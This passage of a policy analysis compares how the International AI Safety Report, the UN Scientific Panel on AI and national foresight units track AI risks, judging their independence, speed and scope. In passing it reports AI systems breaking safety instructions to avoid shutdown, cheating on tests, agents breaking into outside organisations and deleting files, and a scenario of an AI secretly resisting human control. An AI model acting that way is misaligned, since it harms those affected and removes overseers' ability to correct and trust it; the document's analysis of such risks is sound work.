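Bengio does not wait for requests, a freedom that the directors of the old US office lacked. The 2026 edition at least touches on most of the eight subjects that a scanner of AI would need to watch, including two that the British institute mostly does not cover. It found no effect on total employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. It also reported that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, while adoption probably stayed below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

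The report has no separate section on state competition. The second edition also dropped bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, which the first had covered, to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier, partly to avoid overlapping with the UN panel. This division of labour is reasonable if the UN panel covers those subjects, but a government that reads only this report would miss them.

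The omission of concentration of power is stranger. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes in a foreword that the edition reviews the subject, but the contents page lists no section on it. Bengio told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that the public and the media pay too little attention to how AI could help companies keep monopolies or politicians hold on to power. As chair he controls the scope, so he could give the subject a chapter in the next edition.

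The report's rules also forbid policy recommendations. The former US Office of Technology Assessment had a similar custom, but it did set out policy options. The International AI Safety Report instead reviews how developers and governments manage risks and lists gaps in the evidence, to help policymakers with the "evidence dilemma" of acting too early or too late. Leaving out recommendations makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to support the same document, but officials still have to decide for themselves how to respond.

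### Independence and government backing

The report is more independent in its content than in its organisation. Britain chose the chair, provides most of the secretariat, owns the copyright and publishes the Key Updates in a ministry's research series. The UK government (2025) agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until they found a suitable long-term international home, and British officials were still running it a year later. If the British government lost interest, it could stall the report by moving nine people to other jobs.

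The writers' ties to industry look modest. Most work at universities and non-profit research groups, and none lists a leading AI developer as an employer. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among 18 companies that reviewed the 2026 draft. Company reviewers can correct mistakes that nobody else would notice and also press for gentler wording, although Bengio's team decides which comments to use.

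AI companies have more influence as sources of evidence. The International AI Safety Report relies on their security analyses for part of its account of cyberattacks. It also relies on developers' own accounts when it reports that several firms added safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. The reference list marks companies' own publications with an asterisk, but outsiders cannot check a test that only the developer could run.

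Under the 2024 rules, every country present at Bletchley, including the United States and China, could nominate a panel member. The first edition, from January 2025, had a panel from 30 countries, plus nominees from the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations, and it listed the US Department of Commerce. The 2026 edition lists 29 countries, including China but not the United States, and the same three bodies. Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to put its name to the final version.

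The department did not explain the decision, but it fits the Trump administration's general policy. At the summit in New Delhi that month, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to Common Dreams' *Bucking 'Huge Consensus' at India Summit, Trump Admin Opposes Global AI Guardrails* (2026). The report's quality has probably suffered little, because American scientists still wrote and reviewed much of the text and American companies commented on it. Its standing in Washington has probably suffered more, which matters because most of the leading developers are American.

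Countries commit to very little by staying on the report's panel. Panel members give only technical feedback, and according to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. China's presence therefore shows that its government is willing to discuss the evidence, but quoting the report as China's opinion would be a mistake.

### Objections to the method

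A multi-author Carnegie Endowment paper (2024) credited the project with accomplishing a great deal in a short time but raised concerns about its narrow scope and short mandate. It proposed two separate reports, one of them under the UN. Three objections apply more directly to the project's use as an early-warning system.

One concern is that review by over 100 experts will weaken the International AI Safety Report's warnings. The procedure gives some protection, because neither the panel nor the reviewers can block a sentence. The contributors also disagree openly outside the report. Geoffrey Hinton, who fears that AI could destroy humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who regards it as a normal technology that will spread slowly, both advised on the 2026 edition. If both accept a finding, an official can be fairly confident in it.

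But the objection has some force. Speaking for himself at the launch, Bengio told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and that safeguards were falling further behind. The edition uses much calmer language about loss of control. Publishing forecasts from named groups, and showing how much they disagree, would preserve the minority's warnings better than careful wording that everyone can accept. The Forecasting Research Institute's contribution is a first step towards this.

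Another complaint is that the report gives little space to benefits. The executive summary covers them in a single paragraph, which mentions health care, research and education. Bengio's team can fairly answer that governments asked them to study safety, and that companies spend heavily on advertising the benefits. The gap still matters for horizon scanning, because the British definition includes opportunities, and a health ministry also loses out when it learns late about a useful diagnostic tool.

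The report's hardest limit to remove is that it can include only what researchers have already found and, in practice, mostly what they have published. Its writers run no tests and have no right of access to unreleased models. They can usefully scan for patterns across hundreds of papers, but they will not learn of a weak signal inside a developer's laboratory until somebody writes it down.

The secretariat works inside an institute that does have access, but that doesn't help much either. The British institute's staff had their estimate of faster AI progress in hacking by February 2026 but did not publish it until May. A short Key Update in March could have given it to every government on the panel two months earlier.

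## How independent, expert and fast is the UN scientific panel on AI?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI belongs to the United Nations, so its findings go to all 193 member states. Only 29 countries were on the advisory panel for the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Few of the other countries have a safety institute, and for many of them the UN panel is probably the only source of official scientific advice on AI that they helped commission.

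### How governments set it up

In September 2024 governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology. It promised a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where states and other interested groups compare their approaches. The UN General Assembly set up both on 26 August 2025 with resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution requires the panel to publish one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and lets it add shorter thematic briefs when it sees fit. The reports must draw on existing research and may not prescribe policy.

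The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States forced a vote on the appointment of the members. According to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*, 117 countries voted for the proposed list and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 countries did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

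Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the US mission, called the panel an overreach. She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and she complained about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members. The point about authority is weak, because the panel cannot set or enforce rules. The complaint about transparency is stronger. The UN ran an open call with published criteria, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. Three UN bodies then reviewed the candidates, and Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a single list of 40, but outsiders cannot tell why those 40 were chosen over the other applicants.

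### Who the members are

Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they do not represent their employers or governments. They come from 37 countries, and no country or employer may have more than two members. The resolution also bars UN employees. The panel has 19 women and 21 men. Most are AI researchers, but others specialise in law, health, ethics and children's lives online. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

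The panel has a wider range of expertise than any safety institute, so it can notice problems that a team of testers in London would probably miss. For example, its first report described how machine translation into Tigrinya, a language spoken by seven to nine million people in Eritrea and Ethiopia, had turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Hospitals in those countries would want to know about such errors more urgently than about a model's score on a hacking test.

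Under the resolution, the panel's job is to synthesise and analyse existing research, and it has no right to test models or see companies' documents. Members who work for AI companies may know more than outsiders, but they probably can't put confidential information in a UN report.

### What the panel found in four months

The UN Scientific Panel on AI held its first meeting online on 3 March 2026. It published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July, 120 days later. In that time the members held more than 60 online meetings and spent three days together in Madrid.

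The panel's central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. It cited one study that found that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can finish was doubling every four to seven months. The panel also wrote that AI systems had broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down, and that there were no scientific guarantees that agents would obey instructions.

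Much of the report concerns unequal access to AI. Over a billion people use conversational AI every week, but the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. The panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from binding laws to voluntary company pledges, and found that few are measured for effectiveness.

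The panel also covered the concentration of power, which has no section of its own in the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The panel warned that a few firms and countries holding most AI capability "could enable authoritarian capture". Members from China, Russia and Iran signed up to the report, as did employees of large technology companies. The warning names no country or company, which no doubt made it easier to accept, but it is some evidence that the panel can publish uncomfortable findings.

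### What it left thin

Guterres had asked for a full assessment by July, and the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel still describes an "inaugural annual report" for that month. Bengio told the General Assembly on 19 June that the panel had decided on a preliminary report because it did not have time to be comprehensive, according to an automatic transcript (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026)).

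The haste shows most in the economics. The panel's chapter on AI science runs to about four pages, while the one on economic implications, which has to cover productivity, jobs and development, gets about one. The panel admitted that it could not yet say whether savings on individual tasks will add up to growth for whole economies, or how AI will change the labour market. It listed five other areas where it could not draw confident conclusions:

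- how far AI helps terrorists or criminals make chemical and biological weapons
- AI's environmental costs
- the effects of its supply chain, from mining to discarded hardware
- whether governance instruments work in practice
- how AI's effects on individuals build up into effects on societies

Governments can use a list like this to decide which research to fund. But it includes several of the questions a minister would most like answered, and a reader can't tell which gaps come from a lack of evidence and which from a lack of time.

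The UN panel's report probably also had less outside review than the International AI Safety Report. The panel may consult outsiders informally, but in June Bengio said it might later set up a mechanism for consulting them, and the panel's report describes wider consultation as a next step.

Governments limited the panel to non-military AI, which leaves a gap that more time would not fill. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reports that a June 2025 draft spelled out this restriction. The panel therefore left out autonomous weapons, as well as chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military. Of the eight subjects that an AI scanner would need to watch, the panel can cover state competition least, because it can count supercomputers but could not analyse an arms race.

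Eryk Salvaggio, a critic writing for Tech Policy Press, argued in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026) that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train the systems, and that governments will copy this omission into policy. The panel did define AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", with no mention of who builds them. But as Salvaggio acknowledged, it also wrote on page 38 that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm, so a government that read past the definition would not conclude that nobody is responsible. The panel would still do well to fix the wording, because people quote definitions more often than later passages.

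### A yearly report and quicker briefs

The panel's *Preliminary Report* page on the UN website says its first full annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The Dialogue will be about ten months after the preliminary report. If AI agents' time horizon doubles every four months, it will grow nearly sixfold in that time.

The preliminary report was fairly up to date when it appeared. It cites a May 2026 blog post about using Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in the Firefox browser, so its latest evidence was no more than two months old, about the same as in the two full editions of the International AI Safety Report. The problem is again the long wait for the next edition.

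Thematic briefs are meant to fill that wait, since they go through less scientific scrutiny than the annual report and the panel can issue them faster. In July it planned briefs on the environment, child safety and governance instruments, and perhaps on particular sectors such as financial markets. It changed its plans after the break-in at Hugging Face and published its first brief, on that incident, on 21 September, about ten weeks after the event. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) called it an "advance unedited version".

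The panel could publish the brief without an outside request or outside approval of its subject, which the old US Office of Technology Assessment could rarely do. Working this fast puts some of the panel's credibility at risk, because a serious mistake in a brief would also damage trust in the annual reports.

The UN describes the panel as an "early-warning system", but the resolution that sets its mandate does not require regular scanning. The panel could fulfil its duties by summarising published research and responding to famous incidents, without ever spotting a weak signal. Its members also have regular jobs, and in the spring they were attending two or three panel meetings a week. To search widely and routinely as well, they will need staff to do most of the searching.

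### Compared with the climate and biodiversity panels

Governments have two well-known models for a scientific panel: the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and its counterpart for nature, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES). Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, compared both with the AI panel in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations.

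| | Climate panel | Biodiversity panel | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for one assessment | Six to seven years | Three years | One year, with briefs in between |
| Who chooses the questions | Experts, with governments' help | Experts, with governments' help | The members |
| Who sets the rules | All member states together | All member states together | Not stated in the resolution |
| Who approves the summary | Governments | Governments | The members |

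This design makes the AI panel much faster. If an AI assessment had begun in early 2020, when Kaplan and colleagues published their paper on scaling laws, and had followed the climate panel's timetable, it would be coming out about now. Its authors would have settled their questions nearly three years before ChatGPT existed.

The AI panel gives up government commitment to its findings. A government that has approved a climate summary line by line has publicly accepted the findings, and its diplomats would look foolish disputing them at the next negotiation. Governments make no such commitment to the AI panel's reports, so a minister who dislikes a finding can ignore it. According to its disclaimer, the panel's work does not represent the official views of any government or of the UN.

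Given the evidence above, I still think this is the right trade-off for AI, though it has serious drawbacks. Government approval has become harder to obtain even for climate science as the subject has become more political, as Oweke noted, and with AI the delay from seeking approval could by itself make the text useless. As a middle course, the Assembly could ask governments to reply in writing to each annual report within a few months. Scientists would keep control of the text, and governments would have to state which findings they accept.

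The AI panel also waters down its findings to reach consensus, a problem people often blame on government approval. Ressa told the Assembly that when 40 scientists must agree, "you build toward the center", and that the July report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Consensus therefore weakens the panel's findings somewhat, without giving them any government's endorsement.

### Independence from governments

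Before the panel existed, governments argued over how much influence they should have on it. The developing countries' bloc wanted governments to have a light role in guiding the panel's administration and governance, and more say in nominating experts. Countries of the Global North fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. A country that can't build or inspect frontier models has good reason to want some influence over the one scientific body open to it. But a channel for Kenya's government to guide the panel would also be open to the governments of China and the United States.

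The resolution required Guterres to give "due consideration" to governments' nominations, but let him draw up the list. Governments can question the co-chairs at the Assembly up to twice a year, but cannot edit or block a report. At the vote on members, China urged the panel to treat helping countries build up their AI capacity as a "core issue", and Iran said the panel must hear the voice of developing countries, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The panel was free to decline both requests.

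Ukraine abstained because it objected to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, over a possible conflict of interest. Every member has promised not to take instructions from any government, but outsiders can't check whether they keep that promise. Some members would also face much worse consequences at home than others for an unwelcome finding. Ressa said that the members had reached consensus remarkably easily across national lines. She is not a neutral witness, but the phrase about authoritarian capture supports her account.

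Governments could still put pressure on the panel in two ways. The panel wrote in July that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". If governments often accepted that offer, they would set much of its agenda, as committee chairs did at the Office of Technology Assessment. The stronger pressure is over the panel's survival. The resolution allows the Assembly to decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The panel's first full report will come out a few months before governments may make that decision.

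### Independence from companies and donors

Governments found it much easier to agree that the panel should be independent of big technology companies. Yet by Oweke's count, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology firms. The limit of two members per country does not prevent this. The two members listed under the United States are Vipin Kumar, a professor, and Martha Palmer, a retired professor, so the four technology employees must count towards other countries.

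Panel member Joëlle Barral of France is an executive at Google DeepMind. On the day the first brief came out, a reporter asked her about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI could kill everyone. She replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Her remark is weak evidence of her employer's influence, because Ressa and Bengio made similar points at the same event, and Bengio is not known for playing down the risks.

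The four members with company ties can't outvote the other 36, and none of them has a veto because the panel needs only broad agreement. They know how companies build these systems, which is valuable on a panel with no access of its own. But the International AI Safety Report gets the same benefit at less risk by using companies only as reviewers, whereas the UN panel has company staff among its authors.

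Money is the other way to influence the panel. Guterres must support it "within existing resources". In an exchange published by the UN, a reporter pointed out when he presented the list of members in February that the UN expected to run out of money by July. The panel therefore relies on donors. The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain have contributed, as has the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation built on the fortune of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar.

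A week after the July report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised these arrangements in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They pointed out that the panel had named its donors without giving amounts or conditions, and had published no declarations of individual members' interests, but stressed that this was not evidence of capture. (Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has itself received money from the Omidyar Network.) The criticism about donors is fair, because the resolution calls for contributions "that are made public in the interest of full transparency", and a list of names without amounts only minimally complies.

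In September the British newspaper Byline Times reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*). A conflict of interest is a reason to check the panel's work, but it doesn't show that the work is biased. The panel's first brief concerned a failure at OpenAI and questioned the way companies train agents, which would be surprising if donors were protecting OpenAI. Still, the UN would have been in a stronger position if it had disclosed the ties before a newspaper did.

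### Independence from the UN itself

UN agencies compete for money and for responsibility over AI, and governments did not want the panel drawn into that competition. They were unwilling to give the whole secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, so the resolution called for support from across the UN system. Guterres then named Amandeep Gill, the head of that office, to coordinate the secretariat. Nine of the 21 people listed as the secretariat in July, including Gill, worked for the digital office. They handle coordination, fundraising and communications. Another nine, from agencies such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, served as rapporteurs.

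The three people who help with editing and drafting belong to the United Nations University and take instructions on the substance of the text only from the panel. The United Nations also states that its officials do not direct the panel's scientific work, and that the panel's findings need no UN review or approval. These protections answer one of the Umeå researchers' worries, that officials or governments might filter the text.

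Tucker and colleagues wanted a clear firewall between the scientists and a secretariat housed in an office with its own policy agenda. The arrangement for the three editors is a small firewall of this kind, but it does not cover fundraising. An office that looks for the panel's donors has some power over which kinds of work the panel can afford. In June, Bengio asked governments to pay for more in-person meetings.

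### The rules nobody wrote down

All member states of the climate and biodiversity panels jointly set those panels' rules on conflicts of interest, preparing reports and making decisions. Resolution 79/325 doesn't specify who should write such rules for the AI panel. Oweke recounts that governments settled for a vague text because they could not agree on detailed principles. At the AI panel's first meeting, Guterres told the members that they would establish their own working methods (United Nations, *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*).

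The panel does not appear to have published any rules of procedure since. Bengio's speech in June gives the best account of how it works. The members formed seven working groups, chose which to join by ranking them, and agreed unanimously that everyone could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings. Each group had a volunteer facilitator with no extra say in decisions. A smaller editorial team, with at least one volunteer from each group, settled urgent questions of wording.

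This seems a sensible way to write a report quickly, but it doesn't address what happens when members disagree. The panel says its mandate includes documenting disagreement as well as consensus, yet its July report presents a "broad consensus" and adds only that members need not endorse every point. Readers can't tell which points any member rejected, or why. The International AI Safety Report's rules already allow for printed dissent, and the UN panel could quickly adopt something similar.

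The resolution requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when nominated, and to keep doing so after they are appointed. It does not require the disclosures to be published, and it sets no procedure for deciding when a member should stay out of a discussion. Tucker and colleagues describe how three other bodies handle conflicts of interest. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The climate panel keeps declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

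The AI panel's known arrangements for handling conflicts of interest most resemble the climate panel's, but without the committee. They might be enough for 40 academics, but the medicines agency is a better model for a panel that includes employees of the companies it assesses, because it also relies on experts who often have links to the industry it watches. Members should also declare interests outside the companies. Bengio, for example, is co-president of LawZero, an AI safety non-profit that presumably finds it easier to raise money when people worry about AI.

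### Two reports and one chair

The 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper, written before governments had created the panel, proposed two scientific assessments of AI. The UN would lead a broad one on all of AI's effects, with experts from every region. Independent scientists would write a narrower, more technical one on the risks of advanced AI, and do it faster. The paper argued that one body would struggle to do both, because winning the whole world's trust takes time and a wide agenda, while keeping up with frontier models takes a small group that can work without much diplomacy.

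On paper, the institutions in place in 2026 match the proposal well. The UN panel covers health, schools, languages and human rights, while the International AI Safety Report concentrates on emerging risks from frontier AI.

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel have partly swapped roles. The report should be the faster of the two, but it has apparently published no update since its February edition, while the panel published a technical brief ten weeks after a major incident. Splitting the work has not kept the United States involved either. It declined to put its name to the report's 2026 edition and days later voted against the panel's members, though a separate technical report might have suited a government that distrusts the UN.

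Bengio's roles in both the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report make the two easier to coordinate. He knows what each is planning and can stop them from accidentally publishing contradictory numbers. He settles the final wording of the report, but at the UN he is one of two co-chairs in a group of 40 that works by consensus.

The drawback is that the two reports can't serve as independent checks on each other. The July report cites the International AI Safety Report several times, including for the "evidence dilemma". If both warn about the same danger, a sceptical finance minister could reasonably give the second warning less weight than an independent one. Any blind spot of Bengio's may also appear in both. Tucker and colleagues complained that the UN panel's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrors the research interests of its most prominent members. They overstated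 this, since much of the July report deals with languages, children and inequality, but the panel can't easily refute them because it hasn't explained how it ranked its subjects.

The two reports would be more useful if different people led them. Bengio's term at the UN runs until early 2029, but the International AI Safety Report could appoint a new chair for its next edition. Otherwise, each report could include a page on where its conclusions differ from the other's.

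## What do government foresight units add?

Government foresight units already do horizon scanning, and they may look at anything a minister might face, from water shortages to war. In Britain, every Whitehall department did some horizon scanning by 2016, according to Civil Service Quarterly's *Horizon scanning helping policy makers in an uncertain world* (2016). After Sir Jon Day's 2013 review, ultimate responsibility for it rested with the cabinet secretary, the country's most senior civil servant. That puts British foresight closer to the centre of government than a scientific panel can be, but its staff are generalists who do not test AI models.

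### How a unit runs a scan

In *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the Government Office for Science advises officials to agree on a scoping question first. A team that asks about the future of the car will miss changes in how people travel without cars. Similarly, a team that asked in 2022 about the future of chatbots would probably have missed AI agents.

Two or three organisers then recruit up to ten scanners from different backgrounds. The scanners read professional journals, foreign newspapers, researchers' social media posts and other people's scans. Each writes roughly one page a week on a single development, explaining how it relates to policy and why it might matter. The office tells them to include ideas that seem irrelevant at first. Organisers record the date, source and subject of each page, so they can see whether too many are about technology and too few about, say, law.

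Ten scanners produce 60 pages in six weeks, and the team meets for half a day to sort the developments they describe. It places each one on a grid of likelihood and impact and asks whether the department already knows about it. About four to eight go into the final report, including some that are unlikely but would do great harm.

A second grid compares importance with certainty. Officials should act now on developments that are important and fairly certain, and keep track of those that are uncertain and seem unimportant, since these may become more important. They use important but uncertain developments to build scenarios, which describe several different futures. They usually choose two independent uncertainties, define two extreme outcomes for each, and describe the four resulting worlds. They then check whether a planned policy would work in all four, which the office calls stress-testing.

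The British AI Security Institute found that new software connectors increasingly let AI agents move money by themselves. A scanner in a foresight unit, for example, could have written a page about this, and the team would probably have judged it important and uncertain. The two extreme outcomes would be that people approve every payment or that agents spend freely. The Treasury could then test a fraud policy against both.

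The last step is getting ministers to use the results. The Government Office for Science says that foresight has more impact when decision-makers take part in it than when they are just handed a final report. It suggests interviewing them at the start with seven open questions, including what they would ask a time traveller who knew the outcome. It concedes that the impact is hard to prove, because one of the main benefits is stopping bad ideas from being pursued.

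The method takes little staff time. If a page takes half a day, ten scanners use about as much time as one full-time employee. But the results depend heavily on who the scanners are. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet warns that scanners' biases may lead them to leave out important information. The likelihood grid is also a problem for weak signals, because generalists will tend to rate anything unfamiliar as unlikely.

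### The British work on frontier AI in 2023

The Government Office for Science applied a version of this method to AI before the Bletchley summit. Between April and September 2023, its staff reviewed research and consulted more than 50 experts for *Future risks of frontier AI* (2025), first published in October 2023 and later updated. For that paper and the longer scenarios report that followed, they consulted more than 70 people in total from industry, universities and government.

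The experts disagreed too much for a single forecast to be useful. Their estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, would first arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. The office therefore identified five uncertainties that would do most to shape AI by 2030:

- capability: what the best systems can do, and how quickly they improve
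- ownership, access and constraints: who controls the systems, who can use them, and whether chips or data run short
- safety: whether the systems behave as intended, and whether anyone can verify it
- level and distribution of use: how much people and businesses rely on AI, and for what
- geopolitical context: whether countries cooperate

Each of the five uncertainties had two extreme outcomes, which gives 32 possible combinations. The staff reduced these using morphological analysis, which checks whether each outcome is compatible with every outcome of the other uncertainties, for a total of 40 pairs. Ruling out one pair as incoherent removes the eight combinations that contain it. This left 13 combinations, and experts voted for the five they thought most varied and informative.

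The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) scored each scenario from one to five on every uncertainty. It also described a small public consultation, in which participants put safety ahead of capability and found the benefits of AI harder to imagine than the risks. The office acknowledged that it had worked quickly to be ready for the summit and might have missed some evidence. It did not publish the full report, dated January 2024, until April 2025. Until then, the public had only the shorter versions in the October 2023 paper.

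### How the scenarios compare with late 2026

| 2023 scenario | What it described for about 2030 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Open-source agents cause damage and seize computing power to reach their goals | Agents have broken into outside organisations, but the known culprits came from leading companies |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Narrow AI systems automate jobs, and unemployment rises | The leading systems are general, and the clearest signs of harm are among early-career workers |
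| AI "Wild West" | Many suppliers, including authoritarian states, and widespread misuse | Chinese open models are months behind the American leaders, and criminals use AI in cyberattacks |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Testers cannot tell whether a very general system is hiding something | Models notice some tests and cheat in others |
| AI Disappoints | Progress is slow, and agents see limited use | The best agents have already passed this point |

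The first and fourth scenarios came closest to how AI systems behave, and that behaviour appeared sooner than the office expected. In 2023 it noted that AutoGPT, an early agent, often got stuck in a loop. The office also anticipated that agents would put their goals ahead of avoiding damage, which fairly describes several incidents in 2026. It wrongly expected the trouble to start with open-source developers.

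The "Wild West" scenario came closer to what happened than the office's own market prediction. The October paper named OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta as leading developers, and suggested that Amazon and Apple might join them within 18 months. It named no Chinese company, but the Chinese firm DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model 15 months later. In the scenario, authoritarian states released some of the most advanced models. People writing a scenario can include developments that they would not be willing to predict.

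However, five contrasting scenarios cover so much that some details were almost bound to come true. The important developments that all five left out are more revealing. None of the 2023 narratives described a government influencing who could use the strongest models, but by July 2026 the American government had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to restrict access to some of theirs. Scenarios that avoid describing new policy, like these, will easily miss this kind of change.

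### The 2026 update

The Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026, 32 months after its first set of scenarios. The office involved the AI Security Institute in the new set and made job losses a sixth uncertainty, separate from adoption. Two of the new scenarios assume that AI progress slows, two that it continues and one that it takes off.

Most of the changes moved the range upwards. "AI Disappoints" became "Slow Burn", in which progress slows after 2028 but AI still writes nearly all code by 2030. The lowest score for capability now means systems substantially better than today's. The new "Take-Off" scenario is bleaker than its predecessor, with the leading AI system secretly resisting human control and developers dismissing the warning signs because they are racing rivals.

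Some of the new scenarios were out of date within weeks. In Slow Burn, the mildest scenario for 2030, agents sometimes surprise their operators by deleting emails or documents. The month the office published it, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government agency, so the scenario was already too mild in this respect.

The update also shows how easily generalists can get a technical detail wrong. The Government Office for Science wrote that the length of software tasks AI could complete half the time had grown from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The first date looks like a mistake, since METR's figure of about four minutes belongs to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. That growth is about 7.5 doublings, which implies a doubling time of about three months if it began in March 2024 and nearly five months if it began in March 2023. An official who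 relied on the published dates would overestimate the speed of progress by about half.

The Government Office for Science recommends that scenarios look at least five years ahead, and usually 10 to 20, but its AI scenarios for 2030 now look less than five years ahead. This is hard to avoid with AI, because a scenario for 2040 would have to guess at systems that nobody can yet describe.

The office did not estimate how likely each scenario was. This stops ministers from preparing only for the most probable one, but it also gives them no reason to prepare for Take-Off before Slow Burn. The office suggests that policy teams ask what they would need to measure to know which scenario was approaching. That is the most useful question for a scanner, and the office should answer it centrally. If it published a dozen indicators and checked them every month, officials could see which scenario was becoming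 less likely without waiting years for new scenarios.

### Singapore, Canada, Finland and the European Commission

Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures is a small team in the Strategy Group of the Prime Minister's Office. It trains other ministries in foresight and keeps much of its analysis inside the government. This lets staff be frank with ministers, but outsiders cannot judge whether the centre's account of advanced AI is accurate. The centre can get technical help from Singapore's AI safety institute, which tests AI agents, without hiring its own engineers.

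Policy Horizons Canada sits within the department for employment and social development but serves the entire federal government. In 2024 it listed AI running wild among the ten most serious disruptions that Canada might face, alongside failing health care and attacks on infrastructure. For security, the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister, also co-hosted *AI National Security Scenarios* with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank in Ontario. The resulting report urged governments to act immediately. A think tank can give that kind of advice more easily than civil servants can, and the government's role as co-host makes it harder for officials to claim they were unaware of it.

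In Finland, 17 members of parliament do the scanning as the Committee for the Future, supported by a few staff. Once in each parliamentary term, the government submits a report on the future and the committee responds. This makes legislators discuss long-term questions even when no bill requires it, something the former Office of Technology Assessment never got Congress to do. But members of parliament are not technical experts, and one government report per term is far too slow to track AI. A monthly scan written by someone else could be more useful to the committee.

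The European Commission has more resources than any of these. It publishes a strategic foresight report every year, and its Joint Research Centre employs thousands of staff, including foresight specialists. The 2025 report was about resilience, with technology as one concern among several. The AI Act also lets the Commission demand access to models. If its evaluators regularly shared what they learned with its foresight staff, the Commission could combine broad scanning with detailed knowledge of particular models. The OECD, whose four scenarios the International AI Safety Report used, cannot demand access to models.

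### What ministers can do to a foresight unit

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment studied how American military power would compare with that of other countries 20 to 30 years ahead, using outside contractors for much of the work. President Nixon created it in 1973, and its first director, Andrew Marshall, stayed until January 2015. Few government advisers have been protected from electoral politics for so long. In March 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, abolished the office. He restored it about seven months later with a smaller budget.

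In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, closed the National Intelligence Council's Strategic Futures Group. The group had been responsible for *Global Trends*, a public report on the world over the next two decades that the council issued about once every presidential term. Gabbard's office said the draft of the next edition had broken professional standards to promote a political agenda. The public has not seen the draft, so it cannot check this. Whether or not the accusation was fair, an intelligence chief who disliked a forecast was able to close the unit responsible for it.

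The Office of Technology Assessment was better protected than these two. Hegseth and Gabbard needed only an order to close them, while closing the Office took an election, committee hearings and votes in both chambers, and its supporters could argue for it in public. The Finnish committee is the hardest of these bodies to close, because it belongs to parliament and a prime minister cannot abolish it alone.

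Pressure on a unit can also be much milder than closure. In 2026 Britain's Government Office for Science renamed its "safety" uncertainty "security", a year after ministers did the same to the AI Safety Institute. It also added "Augmented Growth", a hopeful scenario with an economic boom, to give a more balanced picture. The 2023 set had deliberately left out largely favourable scenarios. The office said it chose the new name for clarity, and a hopeful scenario is useful for testing policies. In Take-Off it warned of trouble in "strategically important regions" without naming Taiwan, though an annex states that Taiwan makes over 90% of the most advanced chips. But it also warned that AI could cause existential harm unless governments intervene, which a unit afraid of ministers would probably have cut first.

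### A wide view without access to models

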